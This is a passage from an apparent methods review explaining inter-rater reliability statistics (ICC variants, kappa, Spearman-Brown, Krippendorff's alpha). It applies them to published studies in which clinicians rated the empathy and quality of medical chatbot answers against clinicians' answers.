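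If the same raters score every answer and only the differences between answers matter, a rater who takes seven points off everything does no harm. Dropping severity from the denominator gives the consistency ICC:

81 / (81 + 170) = 0.32

The two are close here because the raters differ only moderately in severity. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, made up a more extreme case, in which three raters score ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. The second rater always gives two points more than the first, and the third always gives four points more than the first. Consistency is 1.00, but Tinsley and Weiss get only 0.18 when they count differences in severity as error. They use the one-way formula, which suits studies where every counsellor has a different set of raters. The usual agreement formula for raters who all score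 the same people gives 0.36.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, applied six versions of the ICC to one set of scores, which four judges had given to six targets:

| Version | One judge | Mean of four judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-way (different judges for each target) | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The one-way values are wrong for these data because the same four judges scored everything. The other four values are all correct, but they measure different things. A paper that reports only "ICC = 0.91" may therefore be describing judges who disagree widely about how good anything is. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that researchers who want to defend a rating method could search for the coefficient that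 makes the method look best.

Shrout and Fleiss report that John Bartko, who worked out much of the theory, wanted to limit the term "reliability" to agreement, which would exclude consistency. Shrout and Fleiss disagreed, because if one panel scores everything, its members' severity can't distort a correlation between their scores and another measure. Liljequist and colleagues suggest calculating all three single-rater versions of the intraclass correlation. Nearly equal values mean the raters hardly differ in severity. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, they do differ, and the paper should report both.

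The ordinary Pearson correlation also ignores severity, as well as how widely each rater spreads the scores. Someone who gives three answers 50, 60 and 70 correlates perfectly with someone who gives the same answers 20, 50 and 80. Li and colleagues compared an AI audiologist with human ones, and two of four raters scored each of 116 consultations. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.57 to 0.92 on the three main dimensions, while the single-rater agreement ICCs for the same dimensions were only 0.53 to 0.55. One rater gave the AI an average of 4.81 out of 5 and the human audiologists 3.62. Another gave them 3.74 and 2.37, both more than a point lower. These two raters scored partly different consultations, so severity doesn't explain the whole gap.

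### How much averaging helps

When several raters score an answer, their severities and residuals partly cancel, so the unwanted variance in the mean is the original amount divided by the number of raters. For three raters:

81 / (81 + 219 / 3) = 81 / 154 = 0.53

This is average-rater reliability, as opposed to the single-rater reliability of 0.27. The raters themselves are no better than before.

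The same numbers give the standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed score and the score raters in general would give. It is the square root of the unwanted variance, which is √219 = 14.8 points for one rater and √73 = 8.5 points for the mean of three. If three raters give an answer a mean of 60, the 95% interval for its score runs from about 43 to 77, which covers most of the distance between a cold reply and a warm one.

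The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a mean from the reliability r of one rater and the number of raters m:

reliability of the mean = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula can be rearranged to give the number of raters needed for a chosen reliability. In the example, a single rater's reliability is 0.27, so a reliability of 0.80 requires (0.80 × 0.73) / (0.27 × 0.20) = 10.8, which rounds up to 11 raters.

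| Raters | Reliability of the mean | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 2.7 |

Such a calculation depends on the estimate of r, which is imprecise when the study is small. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored add-on skills for AI agents that do medical research. Their single-rater ICC was 0.300, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.080 to 0.490. To reach 0.80, a future panel would need 10 members if the true value is 0.300, 5 if it is at the upper bound and 46 if it is at the lower bound. Shrout and Fleiss recommend planning from the lower bound, but few clinical teams could recruit 46 raters.

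A high reliability for average ratings can also mislead readers about individual raters. Shrout and Fleiss describe an older study in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The mean ratings had a reliability of 0.90, but a single observer's ratings had a reliability below 0.30 (about 0.23 by the Spearman-Brown formula). The researcher reported only the 0.90 but drew conclusions about single observers. Researchers could make the same mistake with empathy ratings of chatbots, because thirty raters can establish very precisely how warm an answer seems on average even when one patient's reaction is hard to predict.

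Raters have to work independently. Ten Hove and colleagues point out that if raters discuss their scores and settle their differences, the ICC of the revised scores no longer measures reliability.

Consistency also depends on how researchers divide the answers among raters. The consistency formula leaves out severity because it assumes that every rater scores every answer. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, three of five clinicians judged each exchange, so an exchange could score well because it drew the three most lenient. Ten Hove and colleagues therefore add a share of the severity variance back to the error, and the share grows as answers have fewer raters in common. With three raters drawn at random from five, the share is 0.13, so about 6.5 of the severity variance of 49 is added back. With severity of this size, dividing the work this way lowers the consistency of a three-rater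 mean only slightly, from 0.59 if the same three people score everything to 0.56. If no two answers share a rater, it is 0.53.

### The same raters, a lower ICC

The ICC depends on the answers as well as the raters. Suppose the panel in the example moves on to a newer set of chatbots, all of them good, and the variance between answers falls from 81 to 20. The raters are exactly as severe and as noisy as before:

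20 / (20 + 49 + 170) = 0.08

The standard error for one rater is still 14.8 points. Reliability has fallen sharply because the answers differ less in quality, an effect known as range restriction. This effect matters more as chatbots improve, since a panel that could easily rank the uneven answers of 2023 may show very low reliability when every answer is competent.

In a more extreme example, also invented by Tinsley and Weiss, three raters give ten counsellors only 3s, 4s and 5s on the nine-point scale. The raters never differ by more than two points, yet the ICC is slightly below zero. A true share of variance can't be negative, but Liljequist and colleagues explain that negative estimates can occur by chance, most often in small samples. The counsellors may all have been alike, or the raters may have avoided most of the scale. To find out which, Tinsley and Weiss suggest having the same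 raters score people who are known to differ.

Some coefficients avoid the problem by comparing the raters' disagreement with what random scoring would produce. Tinsley and Weiss discuss one of these, Finn's r, which is 0.93 for their ten counsellors. Scores picked at random from 0 to 100 would have a variance of 850, so in the worked example Finn's r is 1 − 219/850 = 0.74, whether the variance between answers is 81 or 20. That is much higher than 0.27 or 0.08, but real raters seldom use the whole scale, so random scoring is an easy standard to beat. Finn's r also can't show whether the panel can tell the answers apart, because it doesn't change when they become indistinguishable.

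Conversely, rating very good and very bad material together raises the ICC, and comparisons of chatbots with clinicians often do this unintentionally. Li and colleagues calculated their ICCs across AI and human consultations combined. The AI's consultations averaged 4.30 and the audiologists' 2.96. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, that gap accounts for more than four fifths of the real variation between consultations. Without it, the single-rater ICC for the overall score would drop from 0.57 to around 0.2. The raters could reliably tell the AI's consultations from the audiologists', but there is much less evidence that they could tell good consultations by audiologists from mediocre ones.

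### Comparing two systems with unreliable raters

Ratings with an ICC of 0.27 can still support a firm conclusion about which of two chatbots is better, because individual scores can be much less reliable when comparing averages than when ranking single answers.

Let the same three raters score both chatbots' answers to the same question, and subtract one mean from the other. Each rater's severity is in both means, so it disappears. What remains is the residual noise of two three-rater means:

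√(170/3 + 170/3) = 10.6 points

On a single question, the noise in the difference is 10.6 points, so only a huge difference would be detectable. Over 100 questions, the residuals largely average out, and the noise in the mean difference falls to 10.6 / √100 ≈ 1.1 points.

The comparison must also account for variation between questions, since each chatbot will do better on some than on others. If 81 is the variance among each chatbot's answers, and how well one chatbot answers a question is unrelated to how well the other does, the standard error rises to 1.7 points. A five-point lead would then be about three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence even though individual raters' scores are mostly noise.

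All this depends on the same people scoring both chatbots. If one panel of three scores the first chatbot and another panel scores the second, the difference in the panels' severity adds an error of √(49/3 + 49/3) = 5.7 points, and asking more questions won't reduce it. When each rater scores both chatbots, researchers can calculate the difference for each rater and then pool the differences. Shrout and Fleiss note that differences in the raters' average level then add nothing to the error.

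Even on a shared panel, raters can differ in how much they prefer one system as well as in how severely they mark. Someone who dislikes bullet points will mark down a chatbot on every question where it uses them. This dislike is part of the model's residual, but it doesn't average out over questions, as the calculation of the 1.1 assumes. Li and colleagues found that all four of their raters favoured the AI audiologist, by 0.64, 1.19, 1.38 and 2.34 points on a five-point scale.

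The reported 95% confidence interval for the average lead of 1.35 points is 1.15 to 1.54. It accounts for variation between cases, but not for the possibility that other raters would have scored differently. Treating the four raters as a small sample of all audiologists who might have served widens the interval to roughly 0.3 to 2.5. This estimate is crude, partly because the rater with the largest gap scored only consultations in Chinese, where the AI did especially well. Both intervals are above zero, but the size of the AI's lead could be quite different with another panel. Reducing that uncertainty would require more raters rather than more cases.

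Unreliable scores do more harm when researchers want to relate them to something else, such as whether patients followed the advice. Noise in a measurement multiplies its correlations by the square root of its reliability. If an answer's empathy really correlated at 0.50 with following the advice, one rater's scores in the example would correlate at about 0.28, and the mean of three raters' scores at about 0.38. Researchers could wrongly conclude that empathy hardly matters because they used too few raters.

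### Categories and rankings

The ICC suits numerical scores. For checklists, categories and rankings, researchers use other coefficients:

| What raters give | Number of raters | Usual coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Two | Cohen's kappa |
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Three or more | Fleiss' kappa |
| Points on a short ordered scale | Two | Weighted kappa |
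| Any of these, with some scores missing | Any number | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Rankings | Two | Kendall's tau |
| Rankings | Three or more | Kendall's W |

Cohen's kappa starts from the percentage of cases in which two raters agree and subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance, given how often each says yes. It then divides by the most they could have gained over chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

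Fleiss' kappa can measure agreement among more than two raters and doesn't require the same people to judge every item. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating the policies of scientific journals, uses Fleiss' kappa because the answers are yes or no and different groups rate different journals. A large checklist study that divides chatbot answers among physicians has the same design.

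On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, scores one step apart get three quarters of full credit and scores two steps apart get half. With quadratic weights, small disagreements get even more credit, and the result is usually close to the agreement ICC. The choice of weights can change the result a good deal, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper states them. The experts in *MedSkillAudit* also sorted the skills into ranked categories. They chose the same rank for 37.3% of skills and came within one rank for 74.7%, but the linearly weighted kappa was only 0.27. With few categories, experts can easily come within one rank of each other by chance.

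Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and researchers can adapt it to categories, ranks or numbers by changing how they measure the distance between two ratings.

Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kendall's W measures how far a whole panel agrees on a ranking, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. Low values of W are easy to misread because raters who rank at random score, on average, 1 divided by the number of raters, or about 0.33 for three raters.

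### The kappa paradox

Correcting for chance causes a problem when nearly every answer passes. In this example, two raters judge whether each of 100 answers tells the patient when to seek urgent care. In one set of answers about half do, and in the other almost all do.

| | About half pass | Nearly all pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both raters say yes | 45 | 88 |
| Both raters say no | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
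| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

The raters disagree about ten answers in each set, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.23 in the set where almost every answer passes. This drop, known as the kappa paradox, is another example of range restriction. Two raters who pass most answers will agree on most of them even if they don't read closely.

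The low kappa in the second set reflects real disagreement about which answers fail to mention urgent care, and those are the answers a safety reviewer most needs to find. The raters gave 14 "no" verdicts between them, and only 4 of these (29%) matched the other rater's verdict, compared with 95% of "yes" verdicts. Reporting agreement separately for "yes" and "no" shows this disagreement. *Reliability of the PEDro scale*, a study of a checklist for judging clinical trials, reported additional measures of agreement alongside kappa because of the paradox.

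On the audiologists' checklist, for example, pairs of raters agreed in 83% to 100% of cases on whether the follow-up advice was appropriate, but the ICC for that item was 0.33. Most of their answers were yes (99% for the AI's consultations and 80% for the human ones). The ICC for whether the consultation recommended appropriate tests was 0.02. Readers could think these items dependable if they saw only the percentages, or think the raters careless if they saw only the ICCs.

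### What counts as good agreement

Papers usually describe a coefficient with a word. For kappa, many use a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". For the ICC, they commonly use a guideline by Koo and Li. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives its categories as "poor" below 0.50, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.90 and "excellent" above that.

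Researchers disagree about what Koo and Li's guideline contains. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which had listeners judge recordings of acted emotions, attributes to Koo and Li a more lenient scale, on which "good" starts at 0.60 and "excellent" at 0.75. Researchers usually attribute that scale to the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti. An ICC of 0.62 is "good" on Cicchetti's scale but "moderate" on Koo and Li's.

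The labels would be doubtful even if everyone used the same ones. In the worked example, a panel that always rates the same way has an ICC of 0.08, 0.27, 0.53 or 0.80, depending on how varied the answers are and how many raters' scores the researchers average. Calling the panel "poor" or "good" attributes to the raters a result that depends partly on the answers and the study design. The estimate is also often too imprecise for a label. In *MedSkillAudit*, for example, the confidence interval runs from almost no reliability to the edge of "moderate".

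Reliability limits make more sense when they are tied to a purpose. *Reliability of the PEDro scale* follows a guideline that sets the minimum at 0.70 for comparing groups and 0.90 for judging individuals. The lower limit for groups is reasonable because errors in single scores average out across a group. Yet a three-rater panel with a reliability of 0.53 would fall below that limit, even though it could measure the difference between two chatbots to within a couple of points over 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is therefore more useful than any ICC for comparing chatbots. When the aim is to decide whether one answer clears a pass mark of 70, the relevant figure is the standard error of that answer's score, and with three raters a mean of 75 is too close to the pass mark to be sure.

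Agreement between human raters is also a common benchmark, especially for automated graders. *MedSkillAudit* treats the agreement between its two experts as a realistic ceiling for a machine, and counts a system as a credible substitute for a first check if it disagrees with the experts no more than they disagree with each other. But the experts disagree partly because each one's ratings are noisy. A grader that perfectly captured what experts in general think would correlate with one expert at about the square root of the single-rater reliability, or 0.55 when that reliability is 0.30. A grader that only matches the human figure of 0.30 could therefore be much worse than the best possible grader.

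Ten Hove and colleagues ask researchers to publish all the variances along with the ICC. From variances of 81, 49 and 170, a hospital that wants to use a single rater, or a team planning a panel of eight, can calculate the reliability it would get. Neither could do so from an ICC of 0.53 with no further details.

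## How well raters of medical chatbots agree

Published agreement between raters of medical chatbots ranges from below zero to 0.94. Much of this variation comes from how researchers set up the rating and which coefficient they report. The diabetes study by Guo and colleagues gives enough detail to show where its raters' agreement came from.

### Six diabetes clinicians

Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that tracks their glucose level day and night, and many struggle to interpret the graphs. Guo and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-5.1 to explain the graphs using a library of guidelines and patient leaflets. They prepared 12 cases, each pairing a real glucose trace with an invented patient, and chose 12 questions for each case. Some questions were technical and others personal, such as "Other people are doing better than me. Am I failing?"

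Six senior UK clinicians, all with at least ten years' experience, each answered the questions for two cases, and the chatbot answered all 144 questions. The same clinicians then rated the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Three clinicians rated each answer, and none rated their own, which produced 864 ratings.

| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | ICC from the chatbot's lead alone |
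| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 0.324 | 0.590 | 0.24 |
| Actionability | 0.324 | 0.590 | 0.22 |
| Personalization | 0.219 | 0.457 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.214 | 0.449 | 0.14 |
| Guideline adherence | 0.102 | 0.254 | 0.08 |
| Clinical accuracy | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.10 |
| Overall (mean of the six) | 0.272 | 0.529 | 0.22 |

The last column gives a rough estimate, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, of what the single-rater ICC would have been if the clinicians had agreed only that the chatbot's answers were better by the average margin. For overall quality, this estimate is 0.22, about four fifths of the observed ICC of 0.272. For accuracy, it is slightly higher than the observed ICC. The ratings therefore give no evidence that the clinicians agreed on which of the chatbot's answers, or which of their colleagues' answers, were more accurate.

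Guo and colleagues also calculated the overall ICC separately for each source and found 0.154 for the chatbot's answers and 0.045 for the clinicians' answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If those estimates are right, ranking the chatbot's answers with a reliability of 0.80 would take 22 raters, and ranking the clinicians' answers would take 85. Three ratings per answer were enough to show that this panel preferred the chatbot, but they would be of little use to a developer trying to find the chatbot's weakest answers.

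The clinicians' answers received more varied scores than the chatbot's (a standard deviation of 0.90 against 0.57), yet less of that variation reflected agreement among the raters. Answer length may partly explain this. One clinician's answers averaged only 40 words, which one colleague might find efficient and another abrupt.

The raters correctly identified who had written an answer in 80.7% of all ratings, and in 87.5% of those where they made a definite guess. Five of the six were right in 82.3% to 100% of their definite guesses, while the sixth did no better than chance. Some of the raters' agreement may therefore reflect a shared opinion of the chatbot's style, or of chatbots in general.

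The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250 words to the clinicians. In a statistical model, word count had no significant association with overall quality. Longer answers from clinicians scored slightly lower for empathy, by about 0.24 points per 100 words, but the chatbot's answers showed no such pattern. So the raters do not seem to have simply rewarded length. However, the chatbot's and clinicians' answers overlapped little in length, and individual clinicians' averages ranged from 40 to 191 words, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of who wrote the answer.

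### High approval without agreement

Raters can like most of a chatbot's answers and still not agree at all about which are better. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026) put 15 common questions about emergency care to the old ChatGPT 3.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Eight clinicians rated how far they agreed that the replies were complete, empathetic, clear and of suitable length.

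| Quality | Raters agreeing or strongly agreeing | ICC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 79% | −0.180 |
| Empathy and professionalism | 72% | −0.175 |
| Length and detail | 71% | 0.054 |
| Completeness | 65% | 0.021 |

Approval averaged 72% across the four qualities and was above 70% on three of them, although Gerhardinger and colleagues write that it was above 70% on all four.

Approval can be this high even when the ICC is zero. Suppose that eight raters each approve of the replies to 12 out of 15 questions, but each rejects a different set of three. Approval is 80%, but nobody could use the ratings to decide which replies to rewrite.

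The negative values probably indicate little or no agreement rather than active disagreement, though Gerhardinger and colleagues describe them as agreement below chance. If all eight clinicians scored every question, a single-rater ICC could not fall much below −0.15, so −0.180 is presumably the reliability of the eight raters' average. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, that corresponds to about −0.02 for one rater.

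The rating form made agreement harder to detect. For these four qualities, the clinicians gave a single score to all three chatbots' replies to a question. If one reply was clear and another confusing, a rater had to average the two or base the score on one of them. This left only 15 sets of replies to compare, and averaging had already removed much of the difference between them. The clinicians also picked the best reply to each question, choosing ChatGPT 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The article gives no measure of agreement for those choices.

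### Empathy can be easier to agree on than quality

Empathy tied for the highest reliability in the diabetes study, although it seems the most personal judgement on a rating form. *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions* (Yüceer-Çetiner, Kazan and colleagues, 2025) also found that raters agreed more on empathy than on quality, in answers about orthognathic surgery, which corrects the position of the jaws. Three surgeons scored 60 answers in Turkish, 20 each from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The ICC was 0.641 for empathy and 0.338 for quality, and the published confidence intervals match those expected for single-rater scores.

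The quality item combined quality, accuracy and comprehensiveness in a single score, so two surgeons who read the same answer equally carefully could score it differently if one cared most about accuracy and the other about completeness. The chatbots' median scores also differed more for empathy (5, 4 and 3.5) than for quality (4.5, 4 and 4). As in the diabetes study, some of the agreement therefore comes from differences between the sources.

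The surgeons agreed most on whether the answer appropriately told the patient to see a qualified professional, a yes-or-no question (Fleiss' kappa = 0.931). They said yes for 95% of Gemini's answers, 65% to 70% of Claude's and 15% to 20% of GPT-4's.

### Two studies with high agreement

Hang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest agreement figures for single raters in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*. A physician and a senior nurse scored 90 answers from Doubao, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and ChatGPT-5.5 Instant on six measures of information quality. Their single-rater, absolute-agreement ICCs were between 0.833 and 0.858. The widest confidence interval was 0.609 to 0.918, for how understandable the answers were, which is still well above anything in the diabetes study.

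Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, report intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) from 0.748 to 0.940. Five senior practitioners scored reports that 60 physicians and 16 language models wrote on 60 real outpatient cases. They rated nine aspects of diagnosis and treatment. Medical advice, the aspect closest to communication, had an ICC of 0.904.

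### Why the figures differ so much

The ICCs from traditional Chinese medicine describe the average of five raters, so they are not comparable with the 0.272 from the diabetes clinicians. Converting everything to one rater narrows the range considerably:

| Study | Raters per item | Published ICC | ICC for one rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gerhardinger and colleagues | 8 | −0.180 to 0.054 | About −0.02 to 0.01 |
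| Guo and colleagues | 3 | 0.087 to 0.324 | 0.087 to 0.324 |
| Yüceer-Çetiner and colleagues | 3 | 0.338 and 0.641 | 0.338 and 0.641 |
| Xie and colleagues | 5 | 0.748 to 0.940 | About 0.37 to 0.76 |
| Hang and colleagues | 2 | 0.833 to 0.858 | 0.833 to 0.858 |

Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of coefficient as on the raters. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), which is about research software rather than chatbots, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.443 and an ICC of 0.888 for the same set of expert ratings. The ICC is for averaged scores and ignores differences in how harshly raters score, while alpha counts those differences as disagreement.

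Including reports that any expert would mark down raises the ICC, and the reports on traditional Chinese medicine included some of these. One specialised model, BianCang, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis, and another, HuatuoGPT-2, prescribed the same herbal decoction in 32 cases. For the choice of prescription, the five-rater ICC was 0.870 for all reports and 0.668 for the physicians' reports alone.

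At least half of the 90 answers about oesophageal cancer averaged exactly 4 out of 5 on the Global Quality Score. Differences between answers can't explain the ICC of 0.858, so the physician and the nurse must have given nearly identical scores.

Hang and colleagues trained both raters on the scoring criteria and had them practise on ten pilot answers, which is the most likely reason the raters agreed so closely. Most of the instruments are also lists of narrow items, such as whether the answer mentions areas of uncertainty. But narrow items can't fully explain the agreement, because the Global Quality Score is a single broad judgement, much like the one on which the jaw surgeons reached only 0.338.

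Guidance doesn't always work this well. Guo and colleagues explained to their raters how to apply two of the six qualities, actionability and guideline adherence, to questions that were mostly about understanding. Actionability tied for the highest ICC, but guideline adherence had the second lowest. The raters had no practice round, and practice may be what matters, because two people can accept the same definition and not realize they apply it differently until they compare scores.

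Training can also make raters agree on a rule that patients don't share, such as giving a 4 for empathy whenever a reply names the patient's emotion.

**Factual and subjective items.** Studies differ on whether raters agree more about factual items or subjective ones. In simulated video consultations, *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) found more consistent rankings for taking a family history than for explaining information clearly. The diabetes clinicians, however, agreed least about accuracy, and the audiologists in the study by Li and colleagues agreed a little more about responding to emotions (0.488) than about interpreting hearing tests (0.396).

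Agreement seems to depend more on whether raters can see what they are judging in the text. Anyone can check whether an answer tells the patient to see a professional, but rating the accuracy of a competent answer means noticing a subtle error or omission, and each clinician may notice a different one. Even for visible facts, the ICC is high only if the answers differ on them, which is partly why the seven yes-or-no items on the audiologists' form had a median ICC of 0.19, against 0.45 for the graded items.

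No study in the table varied one of these conditions while holding the others constant, so the size of each condition's effect is unknown. Giving practice answers to a random half of a panel would be an easy way to measure the effect of training.

### Is disagreement only noise?

Raters may disagree because of random error or because they want different things from an answer. Researchers often assume random error, in which case a low ICC calls only for a larger panel, since more raters will average the error out. If raters want different things, a larger panel will only give a more precise average of incompatible preferences.

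*Research through Evaluation (RtE) for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* provides evidence of noise in raters' scores. It describes a project at a cancer clinic where a chatbot drafts replies to messages from men with prostate cancer. According to its supplement, two clinicians seemed at first to have opposite tastes. In a small blinded round, one gave the chatbot's replies 3.00 for empathy and the care team's replies 4.16, while the other gave the chatbot 4.70 and the care team 4.53. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) for empathy was −0.02.

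Three clinicians then scored 158 pairs of replies. If the labels in the supplement refer to the same people throughout, the clinician who had marked the chatbot down now gave it 4.55 and the care team 4.44. The other clinician in that earlier disagreement also slightly preferred the chatbot, by 4.86 to 4.61. Their apparent difference in preference had mostly been due to chance in a small sample. The ICC for empathy rose to 0.22, but the ICC for clarity was still only 0.04, probably because every clinician's average clarity score was above 4.6 for both the chatbot and the care team.

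Group averages can also be stable when individual ratings are not. In the connective tissue disease study, the ICC was only 0.109, yet the patients and the rheumatologists ranked the same chatbot first.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) argues that disagreement between raters reflects real differences in how they judge responses. Three experts rated an AI's responses on mental health, and their single-rater ICC was 0.269, almost the same as in the diabetes study. The 95% confidence interval was narrow, from 0.245 to 0.293, so a small sample doesn't explain the low figure. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, which the paper attributes to their different clinical frameworks.

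For boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the ICC was 0.087 and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203. A negative alpha with a positive ICC suggests that some raters consistently scored this quality higher than others did. Such a difference would not average out over more responses, as random noise would. These statistics can't distinguish raters who have a different view of therapy from raters who are just stricter.

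Written reasons are more informative. The diabetes clinicians could explain why they had flagged an answer as a safety concern, and 15 of their 23 comments were about whether the patient qualified for a GLP-1 drug, a diabetes and weight-loss medicine, under the weight limits of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Guo and colleagues expect some disagreement on such points, since clinicians may have trained in different health systems and accept different levels of risk. But whether a patient meets the NHS limits has a correct answer, so it makes sense to look up the rule. If only one of three raters knows it and the other two outvote that rater, the score becomes less accurate.

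Differences in what people want are easiest to see among lay raters. Some caregivers who read answers about childhood infections found them cold, while others found them too empathetic. Suppose that four people score one reply 3, 3, 3 and 3 for empathy and another 5, 5, 1 and 1. Both replies average 3, but making the first one warmer might help all four readers, while for the second it would be better to find out which kind of reader the chatbot is talking to.

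Having the same people score the same answers again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier scores, would help separate noise from real differences of opinion. A rater who gives a reply 2 and then 5 is noisy, but if one rater gives it 2 both times and another gives it 5 both times, they have a real difference of opinion. None of these studies reports doing this. The available evidence suggests that both kinds of disagreement are common, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the low ICCs, but a low ICC doesn't prove that the raters have a principled dispute.

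### Are two raters too few?

Some researchers don't measure agreement. In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026) evaluated 75 chatbot answers to young people with melanoma. Two physicians scored quality and two medical students scored empathy, after a meeting to agree on how to interpret the scales. The researchers left out reliability statistics because they thought estimates from only two raters might be unstable and misleading, particularly for empathy. They considered averaging the two scores sufficient.

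They are right that such an estimate can be imprecise, but a confidence interval would show how imprecise. Hang and colleagues had two raters and published intervals for all six measures. With 75 unrelated answers and a true ICC of 0.50, the interval for two raters would typically run from about 0.31 to 0.65. That is wide, but it would distinguish two fairly consistent raters from two who hardly agreed.

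The melanoma answers came from five questions, each put to three chatbots five times, so many were near repeats. If the five repeats were so alike that they counted as one answer, there would be only 15 distinct answers, and the interval would widen to about 0.02 to 0.79. The repetition is a better reason for caution than the number of raters, and it applies just as much to the study's average scores.

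Reliability still matters when ratings are averaged, because it determines how much averaging helps, and the researchers chose not to calculate it. Averaging two raters' scores would raise a single-rater reliability of 0.27 to 0.43, and one of 0.85 to 0.92.

Calculating reliability also makes researchers go back to each rater's scores, where mistakes are easier to spot. In Jafarnia and colleagues' results table, Copilot and Gemini have identical means and standard deviations on both empathy scales for four of the five questions. Different answers would hardly ever produce that by chance, so it may be a copying error.

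### What CHART asks researchers to report

Medical journals have a guideline for studies like these, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) describes how an international group developed it. The group reviewed 137 early studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of their questions or how many chat sessions they used. It then surveyed 531 people, including clinicians, researchers, journal editors and patients, and a panel of 48 settled the final list of 12 items and 39 subitems.

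Several subitems concern the raters. Researchers should describe how they evaluated the chatbot, the number and backgrounds of the evaluators, whether patients or the public took part, and whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging. They should also explain how they chose the sample size and state which statistical methods and performance measures they used.

No item on the checklist mentions agreement between raters. The closest is "any evaluation of reproducibility", which means whether the chatbot gives the same response again. Researchers following the checklist also define a "ground truth or reference standard" and report how well the chatbot's output matched it. That suits a study of whether advice follows a surgical guideline, but empathy has no such standard, so agreement between raters is one of the few checks available.

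The companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), illustrates each item with invented extracts. In one of them, a surgical resident and a patient partner evaluate the responses, and a senior surgeon helps to "reconcile areas of disagreement". The extract is meant to show complete reporting rather than good methods, but it doesn't say how often the two evaluators disagreed. A researcher who followed it exactly could leave out the same information.

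## Chatbots rated against clinicians, and what else could explain the difference

Raters can disagree about individual answers and still clearly prefer one source. In written comparisons, they usually prefer the chatbot. Howcroft and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots with that of doctors, nurses or other health staff. In 13 of the 15 studies they found, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher. All 15 compared written text, every rater was an observer, and 14 studies used unvalidated measures. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six.

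### The pooled difference

Thirteen studies reported enough data to combine, all of them on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Because the studies used different scales, Howcroft and colleagues converted each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the chatbot's average score minus the clinicians' average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The combined result was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20.

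If chatbot and clinician scores follow bell curves of the same width, a difference of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen chatbot score will be higher than a randomly chosen clinician score about 73% of the time.

Howcroft and colleagues also describe the difference as roughly two points on a 10-point scale. This assumes a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, since 0.87 × 2.3 = 2. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference would be only 1.3 points. One study in the review, on the autoimmune disease lupus, used a scale from 0 to 10, and its results imply a standard deviation of about 2. That would make the difference about 1.7 points, so the description is reasonable but approximate. In the lupus study itself, ChatGPT led by only 0.46 points.

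The standard deviation also depends on whether researchers average their raters' scores first. Averaging reduces the noise, so the same gap in points becomes a larger standardised difference. With the variances from the earlier worked example (81, 49 and 170), a gap of 10 points is 0.58 standard deviations for single ratings and 0.81 for means of three raters.

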